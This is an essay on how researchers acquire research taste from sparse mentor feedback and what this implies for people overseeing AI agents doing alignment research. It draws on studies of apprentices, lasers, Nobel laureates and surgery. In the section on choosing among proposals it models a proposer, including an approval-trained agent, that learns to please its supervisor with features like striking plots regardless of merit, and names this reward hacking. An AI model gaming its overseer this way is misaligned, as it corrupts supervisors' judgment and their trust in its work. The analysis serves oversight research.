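# How Research Taste Is Learned from Little Supervision, and What That Means for Overseeing AI Researchers

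## Research taste, sparse supervision and the AI researcher

Research taste is an informal term for the judgment researchers use to choose problems and approaches, and to decide when to persist, change course or stop, before results show which choice is right. People seem to acquire taste slowly, mostly by doing research near someone who already has it, and that person usually sees only a small part of their work.

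AI developers now give whole research projects to AI agents, programs built on language models that can write code, launch experiments and read the results with little human help. Some of these projects concern AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. Much like a busy thesis supervisor, the people in charge of an agent have to judge from a summary and a few plots whether the work is likely to produce anything worthwhile. So it matters how little feedback is enough to keep research sound, what kind works, and when to give it. Evidence about human apprentices may help, but a thesis supervisor normally knows more about research than the student, and the supervisor of an AI agent may not keep that advantage.

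### What taste covers

*Research Taste*, by Raemon, patrickdward and Robertson, defines research taste as "the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry". It appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write. Chris Olah, who works on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside neural networks), uses the term similarly in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), to mean roughly the ability to choose good problems.

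Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defines taste more broadly. He considers choosing the problem only its most visible part. A researcher also needs taste to judge whether an odd result is worth another week of work, whether a planned experiment could distinguish between two explanations, and which finding is worth sharing. This broader definition is more useful for thinking about supervision, because most of the judgment in a project comes after the problem has been chosen.

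Nanda (2025), in *How I think about my research process*, separates strategic thinking (the overall direction, when to give up or pivot) from tactical thinking (what to do next, what to prioritize), and adds that beginners are rarely good at either. Tactical thinking improves faster because a researcher usually discovers a badly designed experiment within minutes or days, and so may get hundreds of tactical lessons in a year. It can take months or years to discover that a problem was badly chosen, and even then the researcher may not know whether the idea or the execution was at fault. A mentor shortens the wait by giving an opinion immediately. Nanda advises researchers to predict the mentor's answer before asking for it and then study the cases where they were wrong, so that they learn more from the few answers they get.

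Olah starts from the same scarcity of feedback. Testing an idea often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback on taste each year. In Olah's first exercise for getting around this, the researcher lists research ideas, has a respected mentor rate each from 1 to 10, and discusses the ones on which they still disagree after reflection. If a real test takes three months, a mentor who rates twenty ideas in an hour gives as many verdicts as five years of testing. Olah calls the exercise a proxy and is clear that its verdicts are worse than those from real tests.

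The proxy is also biased, because a student who learns to predict a mentor's ratings learns the mentor's taste, including any flaws in it. Olah suggests a separate exercise of asking where one's own research community has been mistaken. In replies that Olah reprints, Christian Szegedy writes that most of his research errors came from listening to respected mentors' criticisms, and Sergey Gorbunov advises junior researchers not to listen to their advisers at all. Olah sees a lot of truth in Szegedy's remark but warns of survivorship bias, since people who ignored good advice and got nowhere seldom write about it. Both sides offer only personal experience as evidence.

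### Direction and execution in one project

Research direction is the question a project pursues and the general approach it takes. Execution is everything else, including the code, training runs, measurements and plots. In a real project, the two are hard to separate.

In November 2023, Kwa began publishing near-daily notes on several alignment projects in *Thomas Kwa's research journal*. One project, with Adrià Garriga-Alonso, aimed to learn how KataGo, a strong Go-playing program, plans ahead. They tried to redirect the network so that it would output the worst move instead of the best. Early results looked good. A remarkably small intervention on the network's internals made it choose almost the worst possible move, as scored by KataGo's own estimate of who is winning. Kwa still suspected something trivial, adapted some visualization code to look at the moves, and saw that the network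 was just playing in the top left or bottom left corner. This discovery took about 14 days of work.

The table pairs what a supervisor would probably hear at a weekly meeting with the choices behind it. The split is a reconstruction from Kwa's entries.

| What the supervisor hears | What the researcher settled alone |
|---|---|
| A small intervention makes KataGo play nearly its worst move | To let the program's own evaluation define "worst"; to keep training before looking at any moves |
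| The network only plays in two corners | To distrust a promising number; to check it by viewing games; to do so after two weeks and not after two days |
| The next run will allow moves only on the third line or above | To repair the project and not drop it; to guess that this rule would rule out trivial answers |
| The project is on hold and a different one comes first | How to rank half a dozen open projects; to allow two days for the next algorithm |

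The research direction was fine, but nobody had looked at the moves. Although that check sounds like a detail of execution, the results could not support any conclusion about planning until someone did it. A supervisor who knew there was a reason to ask could have prevented the delay with one question, "Have you looked at the moves?"

An entry from two weeks later in the journal describes a case of the opposite kind. Kwa had been improving methods for circuit discovery, which is finding the small part of a network that performs a given task, partly in the hope of removing dangerous abilities from models. In one day he found a paper that already did more than half of what he wanted from circuit discovery, and talked to another alignment researcher, Buck Shlegeris. He took from the conversation that anyone who wants to remove capabilities should perhaps optimize for that directly. Kwa concluded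 that he would have to choose between circuit discovery and removing capabilities, a question that more careful execution would not have raised.

Supervisors do not expect to see everything their junior researchers do. *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (Perez, 2024) gives rough weights for what makes a strong collaborator on Ethan Perez's projects, with 70 per cent for getting ideas to work quickly, 20 per cent for driving the direction, and the rest for communication and other qualities. Perez often sets the direction himself when working with newcomers. The weights describe how he judges people, not how many decisions they make, but the 70 per cent includes choosing good next steps between weekly meetings, which is taste in Nanda's sense. A supervisor who sets the direction therefore still leaves a good deal of judgment to the junior researcher.

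Perez also wants collaborators to have so many results that a weekly meeting of 30 or 60 minutes feels too short, so that they have to pick the ones that matter most for the next decision. This is efficient, but the supervisor then judges only the results the collaborator selects. A beginner who has never seen a network get a good score in some trivial way will not raise that concern at the meeting.

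### How sparse the supervision is

Supervision is sparse when feedback is rare, brief or coarse compared with the number of decisions the researcher makes. Nature (2025) surveyed more than 3,700 doctoral students around the world, and about half said their supervisor spent less than an hour a week with them. In the United Kingdom the share was 61 per cent. HEPI's *PhD Life* (2020) puts the average British PhD student's working week at 47 hours, so a weekly one-hour meeting takes up roughly 2 per cent of it.

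Decisions are harder to count than hours, so this estimate is only illustrative. Suppose the student makes one real research decision per working hour and a meeting has time to discuss five. The student then makes about nine decisions for each one the supervisor discusses.

An AI agent that runs for three days between human messages and performs one action a minute, such as editing a file or starting a job, performs 4,320 actions. If one in fifty settles something about the research, the agent makes about 86 research decisions, and a person who comments on five of them has discussed one in seventeen. That is sparser than the student's case, but not drastically. Feedback becomes much sparser when one person oversees several agents at once. Five comments spread across nine agents would cover about one decision in 155. These figures are guesses, and different ones would change the result. If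 one action in ten were a research decision, five comments on a single agent's work would cover only about one decision in 86.

In early 2026, people ordinarily let AI agents work for far less than three days at a time. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median stretch of uninterrupted work by the company's coding agent, Claude Code, lasted about 45 seconds, and only about one stretch in a thousand ran past 45 minutes. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Each human prompt led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. People made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions (what to do, what counts as done) but only 20 per cent of the execution decisions. A language model classified the decisions from transcripts, and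 the work was mostly software rather than research, but the pattern matches the one Perez describes for junior collaborators. The pattern weakens as people hand over more of the planning. In sessions where Claude made over 80 per cent of the planning decisions, it also took the most actions per prompt, about 16.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied long research runs in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, giving agents six days to work on each of two research questions. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and robustness checks. People intervened three times: to fix a software fault, to extend the deadline by a day, and to ask for a more readable paper. None of these interventions concerned the research direction. The agents could consult automated reviewers, so only human supervision was scarce.

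### When the researcher is an AI agent

An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that proposes ideas, runs experiments and interprets results on a problem in AI alignment. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a set-up built at Anthropic that shows the usual division of labour. People chose the problem, the datasets, the models to experiment on and the measure of success, and gave each agent a deliberately vague starting direction. The agents chose how to order the rest of the work. They formed hypotheses, ran small-scale tests, trained models, read the logs, and posted findings and code for the other agents to use.

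A thesis supervisor knows less than the student about last week's results but usually has better judgment about research. Someone supervising an AI researcher may eventually know less about the results without having better judgment. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes millions of lines of code too complicated for people to parse, and raises the possibility that people will no longer be able to verify research ideas. In this project, Wen and colleagues could still follow their agents' ideas, and checking them took far less time than coming up with them would have.

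A weak supervisor is one who is less capable at the task than the system being supervised. Scalable oversight is the search for methods that would let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not fully check unaided. Nobody can yet experiment on systems far beyond human ability in every respect, so researchers often use a small language model in place of the human to supervise a larger one. They then measure how much better the larger model performs than its supervisor.

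Success on this stand-in problem can be measured with one number, the performance gap recovered. It is 0 if the large model ends up no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have done with correct answers to learn from. Wen and colleagues call such problems outcome-gradable, meaning that a score fixed in advance can measure success. An open-ended problem has no agreed score, so somebody has to judge what a result is worth. The kinds of work that Kirgis and colleagues list as falling outside any score are almost by definition matters of taste: choosing which hypotheses to consider, deciding what evidence would settle the question, and recognizing when an approach has failed and the work should start again.

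How much a supervisor has to judge depends on whether the problem has a trustworthy score. With one, an agent can try many ideas and keep what works, and Wen and colleagues think it debatable whether such problems need taste or just diversity. People still have to choose the score, and a bad choice will misdirect every experiment that follows. Without a score, the supervisor has to judge the research itself. Anthropic's researchers concede that alignment often involves these "fuzzier" problems. Some are fuzzier than others, and Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is most optimistic about automating the kinds of alignment research that people can check through experiments or formal methods.

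### Teaching judgment and keeping a project on course

Feedback can improve a researcher's judgment or just rescue the current project. If someone had told Kwa on the second day to look at the moves, the KataGo project might have saved most of two weeks. But saving that time wouldn't show whether Kwa would look at the moves first in the next project without being told. Comparing similar projects with and without feedback can show whether it keeps them on course, but testing whether the researcher learned from it requires removing the supervisor and seeing what the researcher chooses next.

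The two can differ, and even conflict. A supervisor who vetoes every weak idea may get sound papers from a student who has learned little about telling weak ideas from strong ones. Olah describes PhD students who shape their interests to suit their adviser, and thinks this both produces worse research and deprives them of the chance to build taste. Letting a student pursue a doubtful idea for three months sets the project back somewhat, but may teach the student more than a veto would.

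The gap is wider for AI agents. A supervisor's message is added to the text the agent is working from, so it can affect the rest of the run, but it doesn't change the underlying model. The advice carries over to the next project only if someone trains the model on it or the agent keeps notes and uses them well. Note-keeping has been unreliable so far. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test by the research group Epoch AI in which leading models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could write down lessons after each attempt at a complex board game but had not improved after 30 attempts. A board game differs from a research project, but it gives quicker and clearer feedback than research usually can. Wen and colleagues suggest training later agents on the logs from their own agents, because these logs record the dead ends that published papers leave out.

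## Theory of learning judgment from little feedback

Students who leave a good laboratory with better judgment often can't say what their supervisor taught them. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, argued in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) that an apprentice who watches and imitates a master "unconsciously picks up the rules of the art", including some that the master does not know he is following. *Tacit Knowledge*, a guide from the London School of Economics, quotes his conclusion that such an art can't be passed on by written instructions, so it disappears if people stop practising it for a generation.

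Know-how of this kind, which its holder cannot fully put into words, is tacit knowledge. Polanyi's standard example was riding a bicycle. Polanyi (1962) pointed out in *Tacit Knowing* that a cyclist may keep his balance while having an entirely wrong idea of how he does it. Polanyi himself gave the formula for staying upright. A rider who tips to one side has to steer into a curve on that side, with a radius proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of tilt. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, an essay on later theories of the subject, quotes the sociologist Harry Collins's comment that no human can ride by this formula, though a robot with much faster reactions might. A correct written rule may therefore not help a human learner at all.

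Learning by imitation also requires trust. In a passage reprinted in Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority*, Polanyi describes an apprentice who follows the master without being able to explain why the master's methods work. The apprentice has to imitate "uncritically" to absorb the hidden rules. If people learn research taste this way, they pick up their mentors' bad habits as well as their good ones.

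Polanyi assumed that connoisseurship, or expert judgment, survives in science only where nobody has managed to replace it with measurement. By that reasoning, a field needs taste to the extent that it lacks a trustworthy way to score work.

### How much is only unstated

*Tacit Knowledge* finds a weak claim in Polanyi, that people can use rules without being able to state them, and a strong one, that nobody could ever state them. It suggests that Polanyi may use the strong claim to impress and fall back on the weak one because it is easier to defend. The difference matters for supervision, because if only the weak claim is true, mentors could in principle write down much of what they know.

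Collins, who studied how scientists learned to build a new kind of laser, thinks some knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason", and calls it relational tacit knowledge (*Tradition & Discovery*, 2011). An expert may leave it unsaid to keep it secret, or because they don't realize the learner needs to hear it. An example is the question that would have saved Kwa most of two weeks, "Have you looked at the moves?" It is easy to ask once a mentor notices that the student needs it.

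The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected more generally that even when a person knows how to do something but can't explain it, there must still be an answer to how it is done. Cowan, David and Foray (2000) raised similar doubts in economics in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, which they called a sceptical economist's guide to tacit knowledge.

The best evidence for the objection comes from hospitals. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but could not at first say how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and listed the cues they used. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Researchers confirmed the cues with nurses at another hospital,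 then built a training programme for newcomers based on those cues.

So interviews may make teachable much of the skill that experts seem unable to put into words. Commoncog, a blog about expertise, notes that researchers in this tradition often need weeks or months to draw out what an expert knows. Asking experts for their general rules works less well, because people's explanations of their own decisions are unreliable. A mentor who wants to write down their taste would probably do better to go through specific projects they stopped or continued and ask themselves what they noticed at the time.

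Collins also describes a kind of tacit knowledge that he sees no way to make explicit. In his example, a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but judging how far a loaf may depart from the ideal depends on what a community accepts. Judging whether a result is interesting seems to depend on a community in the same way. Collins wrote before modern language models, which learn a great deal about a community's standards from its writing, so his example is now weaker. But he is still right that until somebody states relational knowledge, a learner needs contact with the person who has it.

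### When to trust an intuition

Neither Polanyi nor his critics explain how to tell a master's good rules from bad ones. Kahneman and Klein do better on this. Kahneman had spent his career showing that expert intuition is often flawed, while Klein had studied fire commanders whose intuition was often excellent. They expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed.

Both accept Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is recognition. Something in the situation matches a pattern in memory, and the memory supplies the answer. This can only work under two conditions:

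- The environment has to be regular enough to contain valid cues, meaning stable relationships between things a person could observe and what happens next.
- The person needs an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, through prolonged practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

A regular environment can still contain a lot of chance. Poker is regular because good bets pay off over time, even though many lose. Stock picking and long-term political forecasting don't qualify. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler report a consensus since the 1990s that expert judgment exists but develops only under conditions that can be specified.

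Kahneman and Klein advise judging an intuition by the environment and by the person's history of learning in it, rather than by how confident the person feels. People have no internal signal that separates a skilled intuition from a guess, and redundant, flimsy evidence can make them very confident because it all points the same way.

Scientists seem to do well by this test. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that listed physicists, mathematicians and astronomers among the professions with real expertise, but personnel selectors and college admissions officers among those that performed poorly. Choosing a research project is somewhat like choosing a candidate, because in both cases someone compares descriptions of things that have not happened yet and learns years later how only the chosen one went.

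Kahneman and Klein think that most professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others, which they call fractionated expertise. Auditors, for example, may be good with accounts receivable but much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman is especially concerned about professionals who get plenty of feedback on short-term tasks but only "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous" feedback on long-term judgments. Their success at the short-term tasks makes them overconfident about the long-term judgments. Nanda's distinction between tactical and strategic thinking is very similar. A researcher may have excellent instincts about which experiments to run tomorrow and feel just as sure, with much less reason, about what to work on for the next two years.

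Researchers' mistakes can go uncorrected even in some everyday decisions. In the first experiment Kahneman ran with Amos Tversky, sophisticated methodologists, including two who had written statistics textbooks, chose sample sizes badly when they relied on intuition. The remedy was to calculate the sample size, so a supervisor should not treat every weakness in a project as a matter of taste.

### Research as a learning environment

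The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment kind when feedback is accurate and timely, and wicked when it is missing or misleading. The standard example of a wicked environment is that of an early twentieth-century physician in New York who was famous for spotting typhoid before its symptoms were clear. He examined patients by feeling their tongues and did not wash his hands, so he infected them and his predictions kept coming true.

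Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, made the distinction more precise by comparing the setting where a person learns with the setting where they apply what they learned. The environment is kind if the two settings match or differ only by random error, and wicked if they differ systematically, in which case a larger sample might not help.

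Late results slow learning down, and noisy results slow it further. In principle a researcher could overcome the noise by doing more projects, but a career is too short. Suppose one type of project succeeds 30 per cent of the time and another 15 per cent. By the usual statistical standards (5 per cent significance and 80 per cent power), a researcher would need about 120 projects of each type to tell them apart, which would take sixty years at four projects a year. This calculation exaggerates the difficulty, because people learn more from a project than whether it succeeded. Still, a researcher can learn very little from a personal record of successes and failures alone.

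Learning is even harder when results are missing. Hogarth and colleagues give the example of a manager who hires only people with high test scores, and so never finds out how the others would have performed. Similarly, a supervisor who turns down an idea usually never finds out whether it would have worked. *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition* (Hogarth, 2002) makes the general point that taking one action can prevent a person from learning what the alternatives would have led to. People also tend to avoid whatever went badly the first time, which is called the "hot stove" effect. A researcher who had one bad month with a method may therefore reject it for a decade and never correct a mistaken first impression.

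The manager's choices can also distort the results they do see. If the people hired get excellent mentors, they will do well partly because the manager chose them. A supervisor who gives a favourite project the best student and the most computing time will tend to see that project succeed. Such experience makes a supervisor more confident but not more accurate.

Supervisors who learned to judge proposals by reading students' work may also misjudge proposals from AI agents. A student's clear and thorough write-up is some evidence of careful thought, but an agent can easily produce one for a bad idea. Agents do make it easier to get the missing results for rejected ideas. A supervisor could have them test a small random sample of these ideas and see how often the rejection was wrong, though this would work only for ideas that a small experiment can settle.

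Hogarth and colleagues recommend deliberately creating kind environments. Olah's rating exercise is an attempt to create one, though it trains people to predict the mentor's ratings.

Imitating a mentor need not limit the student to the mentor's level. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study in which Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from personality test profiles and fitted a simple statistical model to each clinician's answers. On new cases, the model was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated, because it lacked the clinician's inconsistency. A student who absorbs a mentor's steady tendencies without the day-to-day variation might therefore surpass the mentor, though imitation won't remove an error that the mentor makes every time.

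### Choosing among proposals

A simple model shows what an imperfect judge can still achieve. A supervisor scores *k* proposals and picks the one with the highest score. Measure both scores and true values in standard deviations from their averages, and let *r* be the correlation between them, so that 0 means the scores are useless and 1 means they are perfect. If scores and values are jointly normal, a proposal with score *s* has an expected true value of *r* × *s*. The top score is on average the expected maximum of *k* independent draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 1.54 for ten draws and 2.51 for a hundred. Therefore

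expected gain = *r* × (expected maximum of *k* standard normals),

where the gain is relative to picking a proposal at random.

| Correlation of scores with true value | Gain from 10 proposals | Gain from 100 proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.92 | 1.50 |
| 1 (perfect judge) | 1.54 | 2.51 |

Doubling the supervisor's accuracy doubles the gain, while multiplying the number of proposals by ten raises it by only about 63 per cent. A supervisor with *r* = 0.3 would need more than 500 proposals to do as well as one with *r* = 0.6 does with ten. With ten proposals each, the supervisor with *r* = 0.3 also chooses a worse-than-average proposal more often, nearly a third of the time compared with about one time in seven at *r* = 0.6.

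If better judges are unavailable, several poor ones may do. Averaging the scores of six judges who each have *r* = 0.3 gives a correlation of about 0.61 if their errors are independent. Colleagues who trained in the same laboratory probably share many errors, so averaging their scores would help less.

These numbers rest on assumptions that often fail. A hundred variations on three ideas offer much less choice than a hundred independent proposals. Average quality may drop as the number of proposals rises. If a few proposals are worth vastly more than the rest, as many people believe is true of research, the normal distribution is wrong, and what matters most is whether the supervisor can recognize the rare exceptional one. The model also takes *r* as given, although people dispute how well someone can judge research they could not have produced.

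With a capable proposer, the assumption most likely to fail is that the supervisor's errors are unrelated to how the proposals were produced. If each score is true value plus error, then at *r* = 0.6 the error has a standard deviation 1.33 times that of true value. Suppose the proposer learns that the supervisor likes striking plots and adds them to some proposals regardless of merit. If this adds another independent error with a standard deviation twice that of true value, the correlation falls to 0.38 and the gain from ten proposals drops from 0.92 to 0.59.

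If the features that please the supervisor come at the expense of substance, *r* can become negative, and then choosing from more proposals makes the expected result worse. At *r* = −0.2, picking the supervisor's favorite of ten proposals gives an expected loss of 0.31, and picking from a hundred gives a loss of 0.50. This is reward hacking, but it doesn't require any intention to deceive. A student who keeps proposing whatever the supervisor liked last time may produce the same result, and so may an agent trained on the supervisor's approval.

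### How often to check

After choosing a good proposal, a researcher still makes many decisions alone. If each decision about direction has a 0.95 probability of being sound, independently of the others, the chance that five in a row are all sound is 0.95^5, or about 77 per cent. For 20 in a row, it is about 36 per cent.

Checking after every five decisions limits how long the researcher keeps building on a mistake, though it doesn't make mistakes less likely. If every check finds and repairs whatever has gone wrong, then with one check at the end of 20 decisions, the first unsound decision and those after it number about 7.8 on average. Adding a check at the halfway point reduces this to about 4.8, and checking after every five reduces it to 2.8. The first extra check lowers the number more than the next two combined, which is encouraging for a supervisor with little time.

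Real checks miss things, and real mistakes are not independent, since one false belief may lead a researcher to make a series of bad decisions. Many unsound decisions also turn out to be harmless. The calculation is most useful for comparing checks with teaching. If the researcher's judgment improved so that one decision in a hundred was unsound instead of one in twenty, the chance of making 20 sound decisions in a row would be about 82 per cent, slightly better than the chance of making five in a row at the old rate. The improvement would also carry over to the next project.

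### What a comment tells the learner

A few comments a month may improve a learner's judgment considerably if the learner treats each one as more than a reward or penalty for the last thing they did. People usually mean their feedback as more than that. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman, Littman and colleagues, 2019) compared two accounts of what teachers are doing. On the reinforcement account, they use praise and blame to make an action more or less likely in future. On the communication account, they are signalling what the learner should do and expect the learner to work out what the signal means.

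Their experiments used simple tasks such as training a virtual animal, and people's feedback fitted the communication account much better. Teachers often rewarded steps in the right direction in a way that would let a learner seeking only reward go back and forth to collect praise repeatedly. A learner who tries to work out what the teacher wants would go straight to the goal. These tasks are far simpler than research, so the experiments support the mechanism but do not show how much a research student learns from one remark.

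The KataGo project illustrates how the mechanism could work there. If a mentor had asked Kwa on the second day whether he had looked at the moves, Kwa might have considered two explanations, equally likely at first: the mentor enjoys Go, or the mentor distrusts any good score until somebody has looked at the raw output. Suppose a Go enthusiast would ask the question at one meeting in ten, and a sceptic would ask it nine times out of ten on hearing such a surprisingly good score. By Bayes' rule, Kwa should then be 90 per cent confident in the second explanation. He could then check the raw output before trusting a good score in every later project that has one. If a few such rules halved his rate of unsound decisions from 5 to 2.5 per cent, his chance of making 20 sound ones in a row would rise from 36 to 60 per cent.

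The learner can also infer the wrong reason for a comment, and then that one comment misleads them many times. A student might conclude that the mentor likes pictures, and bring more of them. Mentors can reduce this risk by adding a sentence on why they asked, although the nurses' case suggests that they will not always know. The learner can also learn from what the mentor doesn't comment on, but only if they know what the mentor looked at. If the mentor studied a plot for ten minutes and said nothing about it, the learner can take that as mild approval, but they can't infer anything from silence about a training log that the mentor never opened.

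## Field studies of apprentices

By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built or were building the TEA laser, a new gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced the year before. The hard part was sending an even electrical discharge through gas at atmospheric pressure without causing an arc. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed scientists at all seven laboratories, and later at the five North American ones that had helped bring the technique to Britain. Learning is unusually easy to trace in this case because a laser either works or doesn't.

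### Contact with someone who has done it

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a TEA laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The people who succeeded outside the Canadian laboratory that invented it had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that had a working laser. Four of the twelve knowledge transfers Collins traced involved someone moving for a long period. Two attempts to learn from a go-between failed. The go-between "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

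Written instructions left out things that nobody thought to mention. In an interview with Physics Today, Collins said that someone building a laser from a circuit diagram, for example, would naturally put the big, heavy capacitor on the bench. The lead to the top electrode would then be too long, and its inductance (its opposition to sudden changes in current) would stop the laser from working. Anyone who had visited another laboratory would have built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

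Contact can also show a learner what doesn't matter. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. Another laboratory tried this and found it impossible. A different British group filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. Collins estimates that sharing these methods would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000, which is as much as the equipment for a laser might cost.

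Even so, a visit was often not enough, because the people with working lasers did not fully understand them. One British group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up. Competition also led some scientists to answer every question but volunteer nothing, which kept their secrets safe because visitors didn't know what to ask. A student who learns only by asking questions at a weekly meeting also doesn't know what to ask, even if the mentor hides nothing.

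Collins admits that he chose a field that suited his argument. The field was so new that few people had picked up the relevant skills in their training, and much of the know-how was visible in the apparatus. His study also mostly covers execution, since these laboratories had already decided to build the laser.

### Learning when to persist

Collins's later study, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), is closer to research taste, because the scientists in it had to learn how long to keep trying. Physicists designing gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors made of a material that rings for a very long time when struck, a property measured by the quality factor, or Q. For about twenty years, a group at Moscow State University had reported Qs of up to 400 million for sapphire, while nobody elsewhere had measured more than about 50 million. Collins drew on observations and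 interviews at Glasgow University, where a team reproduced the high values in 1999.

Members of the Glasgow team spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then worked in Glasgow for a week. Neither visit produced a high Q. The team later spent three weeks trying twenty ways of suspending a crystal Checkhov had left behind, and never measured a Q above about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked his notebooks and found that this crystal was worse than he had told them. He came back in the summer of 1999, and after another week of work, about 90 hours in the laboratory, he and the team measured a Q of over 100 million. A member of the team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

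Some of what the team learned was craft, such as replacing steel piano wire with fine silk thread and greasing the thread by running it behind an ear. But the team's leader told Collins that what they learned "most of all was patience". Previously, if several runs in one morning had given the same Q, they would have been tempted to accept it. Checkhov would keep changing the set-up by tiny amounts for days before he believed such a result.

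He was right to continue because a poor clamp or a badly greased thread drains energy from the crystal and lowers the reading, while very few mistakes can raise it. Several identical low readings may therefore all come from the same loss. A researcher who knows whether errors tend to raise or lower a reading can tell when agreement between runs is weak evidence.

Checkhov was also quicker than the Glasgow team on each run. The team had been spending about two and a half hours per run pumping air out of the chamber, and he halved that by accepting a worse vacuum until the final measurement. If each measurement took 20 minutes, this would allow up to 57 runs in 90 hours instead of 32, ignoring the time needed to hang the crystal. By watching him, the team learned which steps were worth the time to do carefully.

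Watching him also gave them a reason to trust the Moscow result through months of failure. When he predicted that a change would make the reading worse, it did. Their trust was justified, and an Australian group briefly reported an independent replication in July 1999. But the same trust would have kept them working if the Moscow group had been wrong, and we can't tell from one success how often such trust is misplaced.

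Collins thinks scientists could pass on some of this patience in writing. He suggests that papers report how hard a result was to get, for instance that the first success took 17 months and about 165 runs, and that a new sample now takes about seven. He didn't test the idea, but it would add only a few sentences to a paper.

Doctoral students similarly have to learn that it is normal for research experiments to fail often, as well as how to make them work. As undergraduates, they usually did experiments that teachers had arranged to work. Published papers usually leave out the failures, so students depend on supervisors and colleagues to tell them how common failure is.

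Knowing how often sound experimental methods fail helps a student decide when to give up on one. Suppose a sound method fails 80 per cent of the time while someone is learning it. Three attempts in a row will all fail about half the time, so three failures are little reason to stop. A student who believes that sound methods fail only 20 per cent of the time would expect three failures in a row less than once in a hundred times, and might abandon a good project. The percentages are invented, but they show how one remark from a senior colleague about how often sound methods fail could improve many of a student's later decisions.

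### Learning what is worth working on

None of this shows how anyone learns to choose a problem. The best-known evidence on that comes from Harriet Zuckerman, a sociologist who interviewed American Nobel laureates in the early 1960s. The interviews lasted hours at a time, according to *The Matthew Effect in Science, II*. Her book *Scientific Elite* uses interviews with 41 of the 56 laureates then living in the United States, and covers laureates who won prizes between 1907 and 1972.

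The sociologist Robert Merton analysed these interviews in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968). Almost all the laureates stressed finding problems as well as solving them, and they typically said they had acquired their taste in problems while training with outstanding scientists. One recalled a chemist who had "led me to look for important things" instead of working on endless detail. Another had learned that an unimportant experiment is just as hard as an important one, and often harder, a belief that gives a student little reason to choose a minor problem because it looks easier.

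Merton thinks apprentices learned this largely by example. They saw eminent scientists take on hard problems and eventually succeed, which showed them they could aim high too. Presumably they also saw how colleagues' projects turned out. A student in a laboratory with ten projects can see ten outcomes in the time it takes to finish one, which partly makes up for the slow feedback in research.

Some of the direct feedback was very brief. The biologist Seymour Benzer said that Max Delbrück saved him from going "down the biochemical drain" by sending word, in a letter to Benzer's wife, that he should stop writing so many papers. Benzer took the advice. It addressed a whole pattern of work, so it could affect many later choices.

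Merton counted 34 of 55 American laureates who had worked under a Nobel prizewinner when young, and Zuckerman later counted 48 of 92. But these numbers can't show that the masters taught them taste. Zuckerman describes masters and apprentices choosing each other, and *Social stratification in science* (Bukodi et al., 2024) found the same process in two case studies at Cambridge. Talent was also concentrated before anyone won a prize. Six American universities awarded 22 per cent of doctorates in the physical and biological sciences, but 69 per cent of those that went to future laureates. A doctorate from one of the six was therefore about eight times as likely to lead to a Nobel Prize as one from elsewhere.

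The interviews also rely on the memories of successful people, who knew by then which of their choices had worked. Zuckerman compared the laureates' publications with those of a matched sample of scientists, but that comparison can't show whether less successful students of the same masters had heard the same advice. One scientist interviewed by Web of Stories is sure that research is a craft learned from a master, but can't say what the craft consists of: "I don't know the recipe". The interviews are good evidence of what laureates value in a mentor, but much weaker evidence of how they learned the mentor's taste.

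A beginner who joins a good laboratory may not have much contact with the people who have the best judgment. The Transmitter's *How to build a better scientist* describes a review of 60 studies of undergraduate researchers. The undergraduates interacted mostly with postdoctoral researchers and graduate students, who tended to teach technical skills rather than complex scientific reasoning. The review also found that a young scientist needs at least 18 months to progress to analysing data, interpreting findings and devising research questions. Many students leave the laboratory after a semester or two.

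### When trainees lose their practice

Surgical robots removed much of the supervised practice from an apprenticeship that had worked well. In Medical Xpress (2018), Matt Beane, who studies how people learn to work with new technology, describes observing hundreds of robotic and traditional operations at five American hospitals over more than two years and interviewing surgeons and trainees at another 13.

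In traditional open surgery, the senior surgeon needs an assistant, so a trainee helps from the start and gradually does more of the operation. *Shadow Learning* (Beane, 2019) found that this arrangement still worked well. In robotic surgery, the surgeon controls the instruments from a console across the room. *Is Robotic Surgery Highlighting Critical Gaps in Resident Training?* (2018) points out that the surgeon then depends less on an assistant, and that the equipment separates trainer from trainee. The trainee gets to operate only when the surgeon chooses to allow it.

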